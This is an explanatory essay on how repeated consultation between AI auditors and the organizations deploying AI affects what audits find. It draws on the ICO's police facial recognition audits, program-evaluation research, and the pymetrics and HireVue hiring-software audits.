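# How repeated consultation between AI auditors and deployers affects what audits find

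## The stages of an audit and where the deployer can influence it

In an AI audit, an examiner checks an AI system, or the organization that runs it, against a standard or a claim. Police forces, hospitals and technology companies commission audits or submit to them, partly because the people a system affects can rarely inspect it. An outside examiner cannot inspect much alone, because the organization holds the records and passwords and employs the people who know how the system works day to day. So the two sides talk before and throughout the audit, and often again at the next one.

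The evaluator is the outside examiner, called an "auditor" when the work checks something against a standard or a claim. The deployer is the organization that puts the system into use, including a developer that deploys its own models. Consultation means any exchange in which the deployer can influence the evaluator's questions, evidence, wording or next assignment. Repeated consultation forms a feedback loop when the result of one exchange or audit changes the next. Some of this influence improves the audit, such as when a deployer points out that the auditor has misread a log or is testing a feature nobody uses. But the same conversation also gives the deployer a chance to steer the auditor away from problems.

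### One audit of police facial recognition

In August 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a summary of its first audit of police facial recognition. South Wales Police and Gwent Police were using software that compares faces with stored images, either live from cameras or afterwards. The ICO can compel an audit, but these two forces agreed to one. The *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) describes the ICO's method as "a participative approach".

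The first exchange settled the audit's scope: the systems, risks, uses and time period it would examine. The ICO starts from its own analysis of risk, which may include the organization's concerns. On its page for organizations considering an audit, the ICO promises to target "the areas of most interest to both you and the ICO", and a letter of engagement then records the agreement. In this audit, the ICO and the forces agreed to cover live and retrospective facial recognition. A third use, a pilot in which officers check a face with a mobile device, stayed outside the formal part of the audit. The auditors observed it and gave the forces feedback, but because the pilot was so new, they made no recommendations for the forces to accept or reject.

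The agreed scope included whether the design of each system "meets expectations of fairness and accuracy". But the ICO (2025) explained in a blog post on the day of publication that its audits concentrate on governance and the use of personal information, "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology". An audit could therefore miss a fault in the matching algorithm even if the wording of the scope covered it.

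The auditors then read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations, and they depended on the forces for nearly all of this material. In its *Assessment Notice Audit Process Manual*, which covers compulsory audits, the ICO warns its staff to list every document and interview they will need, because the organization can refuse anything they ask for later. Agreeing on an audit's scope therefore partly determines what evidence the auditors will see.

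In this kind of audit, testing means comparing what the rules require with what staff do. The regulator's template, the ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Protection Audit Report*, has a row for each problem, with the control that should exist, how practice falls short of it, a recommendation and a priority. This is close to the general meaning of "finding", which is a stated problem or conclusion together with the evidence for it. Under the manual, auditors hold a session at the end of each day and tell the organization about any substantial concern, so that it can respond while they are still on site. The organization can use the evening to find a missing document, and it also learns early what the report is likely to conclude.

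The organization then checks the draft for factual accuracy. The ICO instructs auditors to change the text only where sufficient evidence supports the request, and to explain any refusal. Organizations can also accept or reject each recommendation, although the manual suggests removing that option from compulsory audits where enforcement may follow. Rejecting a recommendation gives an organization less influence than deleting a finding would, because the report can still include the finding alongside the rejection.

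The ICO published the executive summary in August 2025. It gave both areas its top rating, "high" assurance, and made 17 recommendations, two of them high priority. It named a few weaknesses, mostly in how long the forces kept data and how they kept their documents up to date. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* pointed out that the summary otherwise gave only the priority of each recommendation and which use of the technology it concerned. The ICO did not answer the magazine's questions about this. It called the audit a "snapshot in time" of two forces. A chief superintendent told the press that the forces could now better demonstrate that their use was "fair, legitimate, ethical and proportionate", a claim that covers much more than the auditors had examined.

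After publication comes the repair stage. The ICO normally returns after about six months to check what the organization has done, and it also brings what it learned there to the next organization it audits. In March 2026 it reported on Essex Police and Leicestershire Police. Essex had halted its live deployments over possible inaccuracy and bias before the auditors came. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) urged every force to test routinely for bias, a subject missing from the "key areas for improvement" in the first summary.

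In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025), a deputy commissioner said the office had only just learned of historical bias in the algorithm that forces across the country used to search the Police National Database. She found it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, "despite regular engagement" with the Home Office and police bodies. Her statement shows that a regulator can talk to the police regularly for a long time without being told what it most needs to know, though it does not establish that the August audit missed the bias.

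By August 2026 the ICO had audited five police forces and made 107 recommendations. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*, reports that the forces accepted all of them, wholly or in part, and that the ICO still judged compliance "inconsistent overall". The forces may have accepted every recommendation because the auditors argued well, or because the auditors had learned to recommend what forces would accept.

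### What counts as an audit, and who is doing it

People use "audit" loosely in AI. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 documents about auditing how AI systems fit together with other components and with their surroundings. Fewer than half used the word "auditor". Some auditors were employees and some were outsiders, and one document described a "collaborative" auditor, an outsider who works with the organization to obtain information and access. About two-thirds of the documents (65.5%) described joint processes in which several parties shared oversight, and the system's own developers took part in 46.6%. Consultation is clearly not unusual, though these percentages may not hold outside this branch of auditing.

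*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on the companies that build the most capable models, defines the terms more clearly. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of an AI system or of the organization behind it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, meant to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organization meets a standard. For example, measuring how often a camera misidentifies women is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when somebody compares the result with what the law requires or what the supplier promised.

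Quality managers also classify audits by who does them. In a first-party audit, an organization examines itself. In a second-party audit, the auditor has its own dealings with the organization, as when a police force tests software before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is outside both the organization and its business relationships, as a regulator is. A third-party auditor is not necessarily independent, because it may depend on the deployer for fees, access or the next contract. An independent auditor is free to choose its questions, reach its own conclusions and publish them, without pressure from the deployer or a stake in the result.

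Capture is a lasting shift of an audit's questions or conclusions toward the deployer's interests, whether or not anyone intends it. It has occurred, for example, if auditors stop asking a certain kind of question and after a few rounds no longer notice that they have stopped, but not if they merely soften one sentence.

The usual defence of close consultation rests on contextual validity, the degree to which an evaluation measures what matters in the setting where people use the system. A case from Essex Police shows how an evaluation can lack it. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the force had justified its planned match threshold with laboratory results for another company's algorithm, which it did not use. Later tests covered its own supplier's software. In a University of Cambridge experiment with paid actors,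 the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, while the National Physical Laboratory measured 89% using a standard dataset. The setting may not explain the whole gap, because the force had also been working with the supplier on an update. Still, an auditor who had seen only the laboratory figure would have had a poor idea of how the system performed in Essex.

Checking a company's claims is also different from producing new evidence. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, calls the first "evidence analysis" and the second "fact generation," and complains that writers on AI auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, keep conflating them. Tests for dangerous capabilities generate facts, whereas METR, a nonprofit evaluator, analyzed evidence the company had assembled when it reviewed the AI developer Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. The Frontier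 Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, sees a use for both, since outside assessments may confirm a company's claims or add independent methods and expertise.

Reviewing a company's evidence and running new tests overlap in practice, but the deployer influences them in different ways. A reviewer depends on what the company chose to measure and hand over, while an evaluator who runs new tests depends on the system version, time and permissions the company grants. The South Wales and Gwent audit was mostly evidence analysis. The auditors watched demonstrations but did not measure error rates themselves.

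### Counting the flaws that reach the report

A flaw appears in a published report only if it gets through three steps. It has to be in scope, with probability s. The evaluator has to detect it once it is in scope, with probability d. Then it has to stay in the report through the exchanges over the draft, with probability r. The expected number of findings is the sum of these products over all the flaws in the system:

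expected findings = Σ (s × d × r)

Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality, the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it, corresponds to d × r. The extra term matters because deployers and evaluators often negotiate the scope before the evaluator starts looking for problems.

In an invented example, a system has 40 flaws, 20 in areas the deployer thinks important and 20 elsewhere. Without consultation, the evaluator covers both halves equally, misses many flaws because it lacks inside knowledge, and publishes everything it finds. With consultation, staff show the evaluator where to look, so d doubles. However, the deployer talks the evaluator out of a fifth of its findings, and the scope drifts toward the deployer's concerns.

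| | s | d | r | Expected findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consultation, deployer's concerns | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.6 |
| No consultation, everything else | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Consultation, deployer's concerns | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| Consultation, everything else | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The total number of findings rises from 7.2 to 10.6, but findings outside the deployer's concerns fall by almost half, from 3.6 to 1.9. Someone who saw only the two reports, one listing about seven problems and the other about eleven, would probably think the second audit was more thorough. It was more thorough for the deployer's purposes, but it was worse for anyone harmed by one of the other 20 flaws, even though the evaluator had become twice as good at finding flaws in whatever it examined.

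Consultation does not have to cause this loss. With d at 0.6 and r at 0.8, the expected number of findings in the neglected half is higher than without consultation as long as s stays above 0.375. The loss in the example occurs because s falls to 0.2. An evaluator that accepted all the deployer's help but kept its own list of questions would keep s at 0.6 and expect 5.8 findings in each half.

A count of findings therefore cannot show by itself whether consultation helped, because it treats trivial and grave flaws alike and leaves out any flaws nobody looked for. All 40 flaws in the example are real, but an actual draft also contains mistakes, so a report that goes from ten findings to seven has improved if the three removed were wrong. In a real audit, nobody knows the total number of flaws either. The 17 recommendations in South Wales and Gwent might cover most of what was wrong there or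 a small part of it.

### Why a draft finding disappears

The r in the formula covers only real flaws. Anyone comparing a draft with the published version can see that a finding is missing, but not which of three possible reasons explains it.

The finding may have been mistaken. For example, the auditor may have misread a retention schedule, and the deployer then produced the right one. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct such errors, "while preventing undue influence on conclusions".

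The deployer may instead have repaired the problem before publication. The public benefits from the repair, but if the report then omits the finding, readers never learn that the deployer's own checks missed the problem. An auditor can avoid this by reporting both the flaw and the repair. The Essex audit came close to doing so. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the ICO's audit document revealed the pause in deployments, and the regulator said the force must reduce the risks before resuming.

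The evaluator may also have dropped a true finding while the problem remained, either because the deployer objected or because the evaluator expected an objection and decided that the point was not worth the argument. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information about AI assessments rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. The audit file should contain the refuting evidence if the finding was mistaken, or a record of a change to the system that somebody can retest if the problem was repaired. If it contains neither, the evaluator most likely dropped a true finding, though careless record-keeping would look much the same.

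## What evaluators gain by consulting the people they evaluate

Most professional evaluators think that refusing to discuss a report with the deployer would make the report worse, even if refusing kept every true finding in it. Their arguments come mainly from program evaluation, which judges whether social programs, such as a school curriculum or an HIV prevention service, achieve anything. Since the 1970s, program evaluators have debated how far to involve "stakeholders", the people with an interest in a program or in what a study of it concludes. Professional bodies now treat some involvement as good practice, although Fukunaga's *The Theory of Planned Behavior and Stakeholder Involvement in Program Evaluation* (2015) explains that this support rests on little research.

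### Two traditions and three dimensions

Cousins and Whitmore (1998), in *Framing participatory evaluation*, divided half a century of participatory evaluation into two traditions. In both, evaluators collaborate with a program's stakeholders. One of them, practical participatory evaluation, developed in the United States and Canada from the 1970s, when evaluators wanted decision-makers to make more use of their reports. Its supporters expect people who help with a study to find it more relevant, feel that it is partly theirs, and therefore act on it. The evaluator usually does the technical work, while the stakeholders help define the problem, set the scope and interpret the data.

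Transformative participatory evaluation came out of Latin America and other post-colonial settings, and out of adult education and community development. Its supporters, many of them influenced by the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, care about who creates and controls knowledge. They bring less powerful people into a study to help them investigate their own situation and gain some power to change it, and an evaluation could succeed at this even if no manager read the report.

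Besides the practical and political justifications, Fukunaga describes a third, that people who know a setting help the evaluator reach valid conclusions about it. This is the closest of the three to contextual validity, and probably the one most AI auditors have in mind when they defend talking to deployers.

Cousins and Whitmore compare projects on three dimensions. The first is control over technical decisions, which can lie entirely with the evaluator, entirely with the participants, or anywhere between. This dimension excludes the decision to hold an evaluation. The omission matters for AI because a deployer that volunteers for an audit could also have declined it. The second dimension is who takes part, which ranges from only the main users of the results to every group with a legitimate interest. The third is depth of participation, which ranges from giving views without deciding anything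 to working on everything from the design to the release of the results.

In the audit of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, the regulator, the ICO, kept control of most technical decisions, but the forces helped agree the scope and checked the draft for errors. As the ICO describes it, its audit process gives these roles to the organization under audit and not to the people whose faces the cameras scan.

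### What staff can tell an evaluator

Brandon (1998) argued in *Stakeholder participation for the purpose of helping ensure evaluation validity* that working closely with stakeholders can make an evaluator's findings more valid. Evaluators have usually worked closely with stakeholders to get their findings used, or kept their distance to get valid findings, but Brandon argued that they don't have to choose between the two. On this argument, evaluators consult staff for what they know and don't have to let them decide what the report concludes.

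Consultation can help evaluators choose which questions to ask. In utilization-focused evaluation, which Michael Quinn Patton developed, the guiding principle is "intended use by intended users". In *Analyzing and Engaging Stakeholders*, Patton asks evaluators to identify the stakeholders and which of them will use the results, then clarify the purpose of the evaluation, and then decide who should work on which stages. An evaluator who applied this to a hiring tool would find out who decides whether to keep the tool and what that person is unsure about. In an audit, the deployer may become the only intended user because the auditor is already consulting it. Patton's method does not require that, and an evaluator could just as well name the regulator or the job applicants as intended users.

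A study of a medical school shows how much an evaluation's questions can depend on who suggests them. Brandon, Lindberg and Wang, whose 1993 study Fukunaga summarizes, had to decide which features of a university's medical curriculum to evaluate. They interviewed faculty and students to build a list, used a questionnaire to rank the items, and held a meeting that cut the list to ten. The process brought up features that curriculum evaluations do not usually cover and showed significant differences between what the students and the faculty thought important. The evaluators left the final decision to the faculty and told the students that their role was to influence it through discussion.

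Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, used 74 academic sources to draw up 43 requirements for audits of robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate and criticize the requirements. The practitioners agreed with most of them, which is unsurprising because the requirements sound sensible. Their criticism was more useful because it identified a gap, which the researchers filled with a 44th requirement about components and suppliers outside the deployer's control. The practitioners also refined what the requirements assumed about access and evidence. Nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list turn out better.

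Once evaluators have the data, staff can help interpret it. Suppose an evaluator learns that recruiters overrule a hiring tool in only 3% of cases and concludes that they trust it. The recruiters might explain that overruling it requires a written justification, which they rarely have time to write. The evaluator should check this explanation too, for example by looking at whether overrides become more common in quiet weeks. In an evaluation that Curran and colleagues studied in 2003, also described by Fukunaga, the evaluators handled disagreements similarly, turning stakeholders' concerns into questions they could test against the data. Staff can be badly wrong about their own systems, as Essex Police were when they relied on accuracy figures for an algorithm they did not use.

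People who read a draft evaluation of their work can catch plain mistakes. In the 1990s the evaluator Patton wrote a critical review of a book that David Fetterman, another evaluator, had co-edited, and showed him the manuscript before publication. Fetterman recalls in *The Debate* that he sent back "a long list of corrections and suggestions". Patton adopted those he thought right, and by Fetterman's account they strengthened the criticism in some places. Fetterman was happy with this because the two could then argue about ideas instead of errors. Unlike some organizations under evaluation, though, he could not withhold the reviewer's pay or future access.

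The last benefit is that people may act on the results. Cousins and Whitmore report that the use of an evaluation often depends at least as much on its process as on its findings. In one version of this, which evaluators call "process use", people change how they think or work because they took part, sometimes before there is a report. In surveys that Turnbull published in 1999, teachers were more likely to use an evaluation's findings if they felt that they had influence and had taken part as much as they wanted to. An auditor might reasonably hope for the same from a deployer's engineers, who will have to make most of the repairs.

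### The evidence on use and the evidence on accuracy

The literature on this is large, but much of it consists of evaluators describing their own projects. The most inclusive review, Cousins and Chouinard (2012), covers 121 studies of participatory evaluation from a 15-year period, including reflective accounts in which the evaluator's own experience is sometimes the only evidence. According to Fukunaga, the review's main conclusions are that participation makes the information more valid, increases use of the findings and improves people's ability to carry out evaluations. Most of the studies come from North America, with some from Europe. *Participatory evaluation for development* (Chouinard and Cousins, 2013) later concluded that the review's themes did not fit development projects well.

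Brandon and Fukunaga's 2014 review was much stricter. Of the 466 articles they found on stakeholder involvement published between 1985 and 2010, only 41 were empirical studies that explained how the researchers had collected and analyzed their data. Evaluation use was the most common theme, appearing in the findings of 78% of the 41 studies. That figure includes positive, negative and mixed findings, so it doesn't show how often use increased. Findings about resources were mostly negative because involvement takes up staff time and program money.

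Brandon and Fukunaga's *Methods Used in Empirical Studies of Stakeholder Involvement in Program Evaluation* gives more detail from an earlier count, in which 43 articles remained after they screened 7,580 publications. Of the 43, 31 used data collected during actual evaluations, and 23 of those 31 examined a single case. Sixteen of the 43 covered fewer than 25 people. Surveys and interviews were by far the most common methods, which suggests that much of the evidence is participants' accounts of their own experience. The reviewers could not judge the quality of the literature because the articles contained so little information about their methods.

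Another review, *Research on evaluation use* (Johnson, Greenseid and colleagues, 2009), examined use directly, drawing on 41 empirical studies published between 1986 and 2005 that met minimum quality standards. The reviewers added stakeholder involvement as a new category to the framework they had borrowed because so many of the studies dealt with it (23, by Fukunaga's account). They thought participation might increase use, but about two-thirds of the studies they reviewed had samples of fewer than 12.

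There is moderate support for the claim that people make more use of evaluations they have taken part in, based on many small studies that roughly agree and a plausible explanation. The claim that consultation makes findings more accurate has much less support. Brandon (1998) drew on "a small body of recent research" about small education programs. In the case Curran and colleagues studied, an outside reviewer judged the evaluation accurate after interviewing four stakeholders and reading documents, but Fukunaga complains that the published account does not explain how the evidence led to that judgment. Goodwin (2021), in *Evaluation Review*, also found little research to guide evaluators on stakeholders, except on whether involving them increases use.

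Accuracy is also harder to study, because a researcher would need something to compare the findings with, such as a second evaluation of the same program by people who had not talked to the staff, or faults the program was already known to have. None of the studies that Fukunaga describes in detail had such a comparison. When researchers report that participation improved validity, they mostly rely on the judgment of people who took part in the evaluation or ran it.

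The difference matters for AI audits because consultation might lead a deployer to use a report more either by making it more accurate and relevant or by making it easier to accept. Increased use alone doesn't show which happened. Evaluators have long known that use and quality might conflict, and the case studies in *Stakeholder participation in evaluation design*, at two small human service agencies, were done partly to look for such conflicts.

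### Reasons to keep a distance

The philosopher Michael Scriven went furthest in the other direction. In the early 1970s he proposed goal-free evaluation, in which the evaluator deliberately avoids learning what a program is supposed to achieve. Someone else removes any statement of aims from the documents. The evaluator then looks for whatever effects the program has and judges them against the needs of the people it serves. Scriven thought that evaluators who knew the goals would look for the intended effects and treat all others as side effects, even when one of those was the most important result.

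In an AI audit, the equivalent of a program's goals would be the client's framing, meaning the deployer's account of which risks matter, what counts as evidence and what level of risk is acceptable. An auditor who starts with that account may find it hard to imagine a different one. In goal-free evaluation, the evaluator gives up most of the help described above and may spend weeks learning something that any employee could have explained in a minute. But Scriven pointed out that an evaluator can begin without knowing the goals and learn them later, but cannot unlearn them once they are known. An auditor could follow the same order without adopting the whole method, by writing a list of questions before first meeting the deployer.

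Scriven also became one of the main critics of empowerment evaluation, which takes participation further than most approaches do. Fetterman introduced it in 1993 as president of the American Evaluation Association. *Empowerment evaluation is a systematic way of thinking* defines it as using evaluation "to foster improvement and self-determination". In practice, the people who run a program evaluate it themselves, with a professional evaluator as their coach. Some colleagues were alarmed, and Fetterman replied that those "who fear that we are giving evaluation away are right", a response reprinted in *Celebrating the 21st anniversary of empowerment evaluation with our critical friends* (2017).

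Daniel Stufflebeam, who had led the drafting of professional standards for evaluators, objected in 1994 that evaluation exists to judge what a program is worth. He thought that helping people to help themselves might be admirable but was a different activity. He worried that administrators with an image problem would pay well for a friendly evaluation, and that some evaluators would gladly sell them one. An outsider who coached the client and let it control the conclusions would give those conclusions unearned credibility. Of all the objections, this one applies most directly to AI companies, which can afford to pay for friendly evaluations.

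Scriven (2017) bases his objection in *Empowerment evaluation 21 years later* on three reasons to expect bias when staff evaluate their own program. They are judging their own efforts, they are usually amateurs who may never have done an evaluation, and their coach is an enthusiast for the method who may steer them away from tough checks. He still thinks a good evaluation is possible, but wants safeguards such as an external team, a critical friend, or a hostile evaluation of the evaluation.

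Fetterman and Wandersman (2007), in *Empowerment Evaluation*, reply that in their experience program staff are often very critical of their own work because they are tired of the same problems and want the program to succeed. They have found well-designed empowerment evaluations "more critical and penetrating than many external evaluations". *Celebratory reflections appreciations clarifications and comments* (2017), a later reply to Scriven, makes the same point about people who are tired of working in "broken" environments.

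This is the experience of two people who promote the method, though anyone who has heard employees talk about their own organization will find it believable. In a 2006 review that Fukunaga summarizes, Miller and Campbell examined 46 published cases of empowerment evaluation and found that only seven had empirical data on whether the approach had worked. The other 39 relied on the impressions of the evaluators or other participants. Fetterman and Wandersman object that many of the cases were old and that 12 of the 46 were empowerment evaluations in name only. Those are fair complaints about the sample, but they do not supply the missing comparison with external evaluations.

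Candor also depends on who will read the result. Staff at a youth program may be frank in a workshop meant to improve the program. An AI company's engineers may be just as frank among themselves but far more guarded about a report that regulators, customers and litigants will read, particularly if a lawyer reviews what they say first. Fetterman and Wandersman's argument is therefore a stronger reason to talk to the people who work with a system every day than to trust the organization's official comments on a draft.

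The two sides are closer than the tone of their dispute suggests. Fetterman and Wandersman say that internal and external evaluation can reinforce each other, and Scriven's list of safeguards includes cooperation with an external team. They still disagree about who should make the final decision on the conclusions. For an audit meant to assure the public, Scriven and Stufflebeam seem to have the stronger argument.

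### What the deployer cannot supply

Critics have also accused empowerment evaluation of paying more attention to a program's staff than to the people it serves. Fetterman and Wandersman answer that participants are often a driving force in their evaluations, and that traditional evaluation has the same problem or a worse one. With the second point, they concede much of the criticism. Brandon and Fukunaga found that fewer than 30% of the empirical studies they reviewed reported on beneficiaries' involvement. In Thayer and Fine's 2001 survey of nonprofit organizations, program staff were the most involved group and beneficiaries were most often left out. When beneficiaries did take part, it was usually in data collection rather than design.

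*Working with Stakeholders* traces the word "stakeholder" to the Stanford Research Institute in 1963, where it described people other than stockholders "without whose support the firm would cease to exist". By that definition, a company's suppliers and employees are stakeholders, but a job applicant whom its software rejects is not, because the company can survive without that applicant's support. In 1984, R. Edward Freeman widened the term to anyone who can affect an organization's objectives or is affected by their achievement, which includes the applicant.

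An audit that consults only the deployer adopts only one part of participatory evaluation. It resembles the practical tradition, which tends to include people who already have the power to act on the results. The transformative tradition tends to include the people most affected, and its supporters would see little participation in an audit that leaves those people out. Excluding them also limits how much consultation can improve the audit's validity, because they know things about the setting too.

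Evaluators may find one-sided consultation comfortable, because powerful people are the easiest to hear. In a 2010 simulation that Fukunaga describes, Azzam gave evaluators feedback from different stakeholder groups, and they changed their designs more for powerful groups, especially those with some control over the evaluation's resources. Inviting everybody does not solve this by itself. Mathie and Greene, who wrote about two of their own participatory evaluations in 1997, concluded that powerful and less powerful people would take part to different degrees even if evaluators tried to make participation equal.

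An invented example shows what evaluators can miss when they don't consult the people they evaluate. A hospital uses an AI tool to warn ward staff that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluator runs the tool on last year's records, which include 200 patients with sepsis whom the tool scored. It flags 160 of them, or 80%, and the evaluator prepares to report a fairly good result.

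The ward nurses then mention that the alert often appears after a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, because the tool uses those orders as an input. The evaluator checks the times in the records and finds that this happened with 90 of the 160 patients, so the tool gave a useful warning for only 70 of 200 patients, or 35%. Without the nurses, the evaluator would have tested whether the tool could recognize sepsis, but not whether it did so before the doctors, which is what the hospital needed to know. Consulting the deployer's staff makes the finding much less favorable to the deployer here.

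Next, the evaluator talks to former patients and their families. Some waited for hours in the emergency department before anyone took the measurements that the tool needs, so it never scored them. Others went home without a diagnosis and came back sicker. The evaluator searches the records and finds 50 more patients with sepsis who had no score when it could have helped, which lowers the share of patients with a useful warning to 70 out of 250, or 28%. Several families also say that staff were slow to act when the patient did not speak the local language. The evaluator finds that 60 of the 250 patients needed an interpreter. The tool gave a useful warning for six of them (10%), compared with 64 of the other 190 (34%).

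The evaluator changed what counted as a success after consulting the nurses, and changed whom to count after consulting the patients. The hospital held nearly all the records needed for both corrections. Its staff had no particular reason to suggest the second correction, because people who receive the tool's alerts would not see a patient it never scored as a problem with the tool. The patients could not have known that an antibiotic order triggered the alert. Because either group might have been mistaken, the evaluator checked the records each time.

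The evaluator would need to choose patients carefully. Chouinard and Cousins found that research on participatory evaluation pays very little attention to how evaluators choose participants, and they warn that who does the choosing can matter as much as who is chosen. If the evaluator asked the hospital to suggest former patients, it would probably suggest people who were on good terms with it and easy to reach, and few of them would have needed an interpreter.

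## How the scope of an audit is agreed

The evaluator in the hospital example could follow up the nurses' hint because nobody had put the antibiotic orders off limits. Evaluators who work under contract often have less freedom to follow such leads. They and the deployer agree on the scope in writing before the evaluators see any records, and a question missing from that document may never come up again.

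The deployer usually makes the first proposal, because it commissions the audit and knows which of its products it wants examined. The evaluator then suggests questions of its own for the audit. Each side can refuse what the other suggests, but the evaluator risks more by refusing, because the deployer can withhold the data for a question it dislikes or hire someone else. If a statute sets the questions, neither side can refuse them, although both can still disagree about how to interpret them.

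Scopes tend to shrink through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose a retailer asks a consultant whether its hiring software treats applicants fairly. At the first meeting, the retailer explains that a vendor owns its résumé ranker, so the audit will cover only the software that scores video interviews. At the second, they limit the audit to race and sex bias because the retailer has no data on disability. At the third, they choose one use, graduate recruitment, and one metric, the ratio of pass rates between groups. Then an engineer mentions that a new model is coming, and they agree to examine the version that was running in June.

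Auditors and deployers can narrow an audit's scope in five ways, by system, risk, use, metric and date. If each cut removes a quarter of the flaws still in scope, about 24% (0.75⁵) remain after all five, even though nobody proposed dropping more than a quarter at any one meeting.

### Two audits of hiring software

In 2020 two companies that sell hiring software let outsiders examine it. One was pymetrics, a startup that had job applicants play short online games. Its models recommended applicants who played like an employer's successful staff. The company said it tested every model for bias before an employer used it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from Northeastern University checked this claim in a "cooperative audit", in which outsiders examine a willing company's code and data.

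pymetrics' test used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulators. The tester divides a group's pass rate by the pass rate of the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, which means that an apparently neutral procedure puts the group at a substantial disadvantage.

The auditors asked whether the code applied the rule correctly, whether the models used race or sex as inputs, whether a dishonest client could get a biased model past the tests, whether pymetrics guarded against mistakes by its own staff, and whether its way of cleaning data could distort the results. They kept their methods secret from pymetrics and attacked the system with deliberately skewed training data, but could not produce a biased model that the code missed.

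Before starting, they had also agreed not to question pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule, the metric, or the list of racial and gender groups, or its decision to test models after training. They agreed not to look at combinations of race and gender, such as Black women, either. pymetrics was interested in these combinations, but feared that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulators did not recognize could lead to legal disputes.

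The auditors themselves ruled out other subjects. As computer scientists, they did not feel able to judge whether the games measured anything useful for a job. They also left out pymetrics' "back-testing", the checks the company said it ran on real applicants once a model was in use.

pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university and handed over all the money before it saw the findings. The lead auditor published the contract and budget on a web page, *Algorithm Audits*, along with an agreement in which he promised not to work for a competitor. The team concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to the limits it had listed. Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* reports a looser description from Frida Polli of pymetrics, that the company had hired the team to ensure that its tests "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender". The auditors had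 checked a procedure for preventing disparate impact, which pymetrics ran on a reference group of earlier players. They had not checked what happened to the people who applied for each job.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics' models had screened between December 2018 and December 2022. In the pooled data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of the positions they could test. Those positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications.

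Pooling results across positions can hide a gap in one of them because opposite results offset each other. For example, two jobs might each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants. For the first, the software recommends 30 Black and 50 white applicants, a ratio of 0.6. For the second, it recommends 60 and 50. The pooled totals are 90 and 100, a ratio of 0.9, which hides the gap in the first job. In an earlier analysis, pymetrics' own researchers had also pooled results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, rightly objects that the company's arithmetic was correct but it was asking the wrong question.

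This does not prove the 2020 audit wrong, because the later study covers a longer period and pymetrics may have withdrawn some of the models after its own checks. The auditors had warned that the reference group might not resemble the applicants for a given job, but they were partly reassured by the back-testing, which they had not examined. The disparities appeared in real applicants' results, which the auditors had left to the company to check.

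The other company was HireVue, which sells software for video interviews. It engaged ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), does not mention the fee. ORCAA examined only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, which score recorded answers and games and then rank the candidates. It did not cover assessments that HireVue builds for particular clients, and it considered accuracy only where accuracy affected fairness.

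ORCAA describes its audit as "an extended conversation". It reviewed HireVue's documents and asked people how the system could fail and what that would mean for them. The people it asked included HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and organizations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. ORCAA and HireVue then decided together which concerns were most pressing and listed the steps HireVue would take. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) points out that ORCAA, unlike the Northeastern team, did not audit code.

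This broader conversation uncovered a problem that a check of scores alone would probably have missed. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human to score because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue began scoring those answers automatically, which closed the gap. But ORCAA relied on the company's own account of how far the repairs had progressed. It also could not tell from HireVue's data who had dropped out before starting an assessment, much as the hospital's alerts could not help patients whom the tool never scored.

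ORCAA warned that this was "not a comprehensive audit" and that the case was not necessarily common or representative. It had encouraged HireVue to choose a case that would raise hard questions. HireVue called the assessment "representative" in its announcement, *Industry leadership*, and so presented a result about a single case as evidence about its whole business. It also quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

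### When the law sets the scope

New York City tried to set the scope of hiring audits in advance. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Fines start at $500. As *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains, the audit checks for disparate impact by race or ethnicity and by sex, and the employer must publish a summary with the ratios for each group.

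The law widened the scope in one respect. The audit that HireVue (2023) announced under the city's proposed rules included combinations of race and gender, which the pymetrics contract had ruled out. But the law does not require an auditor to test for disability bias or check whether a tool predicts job performance. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, and how the auditor gets access to the algorithm.

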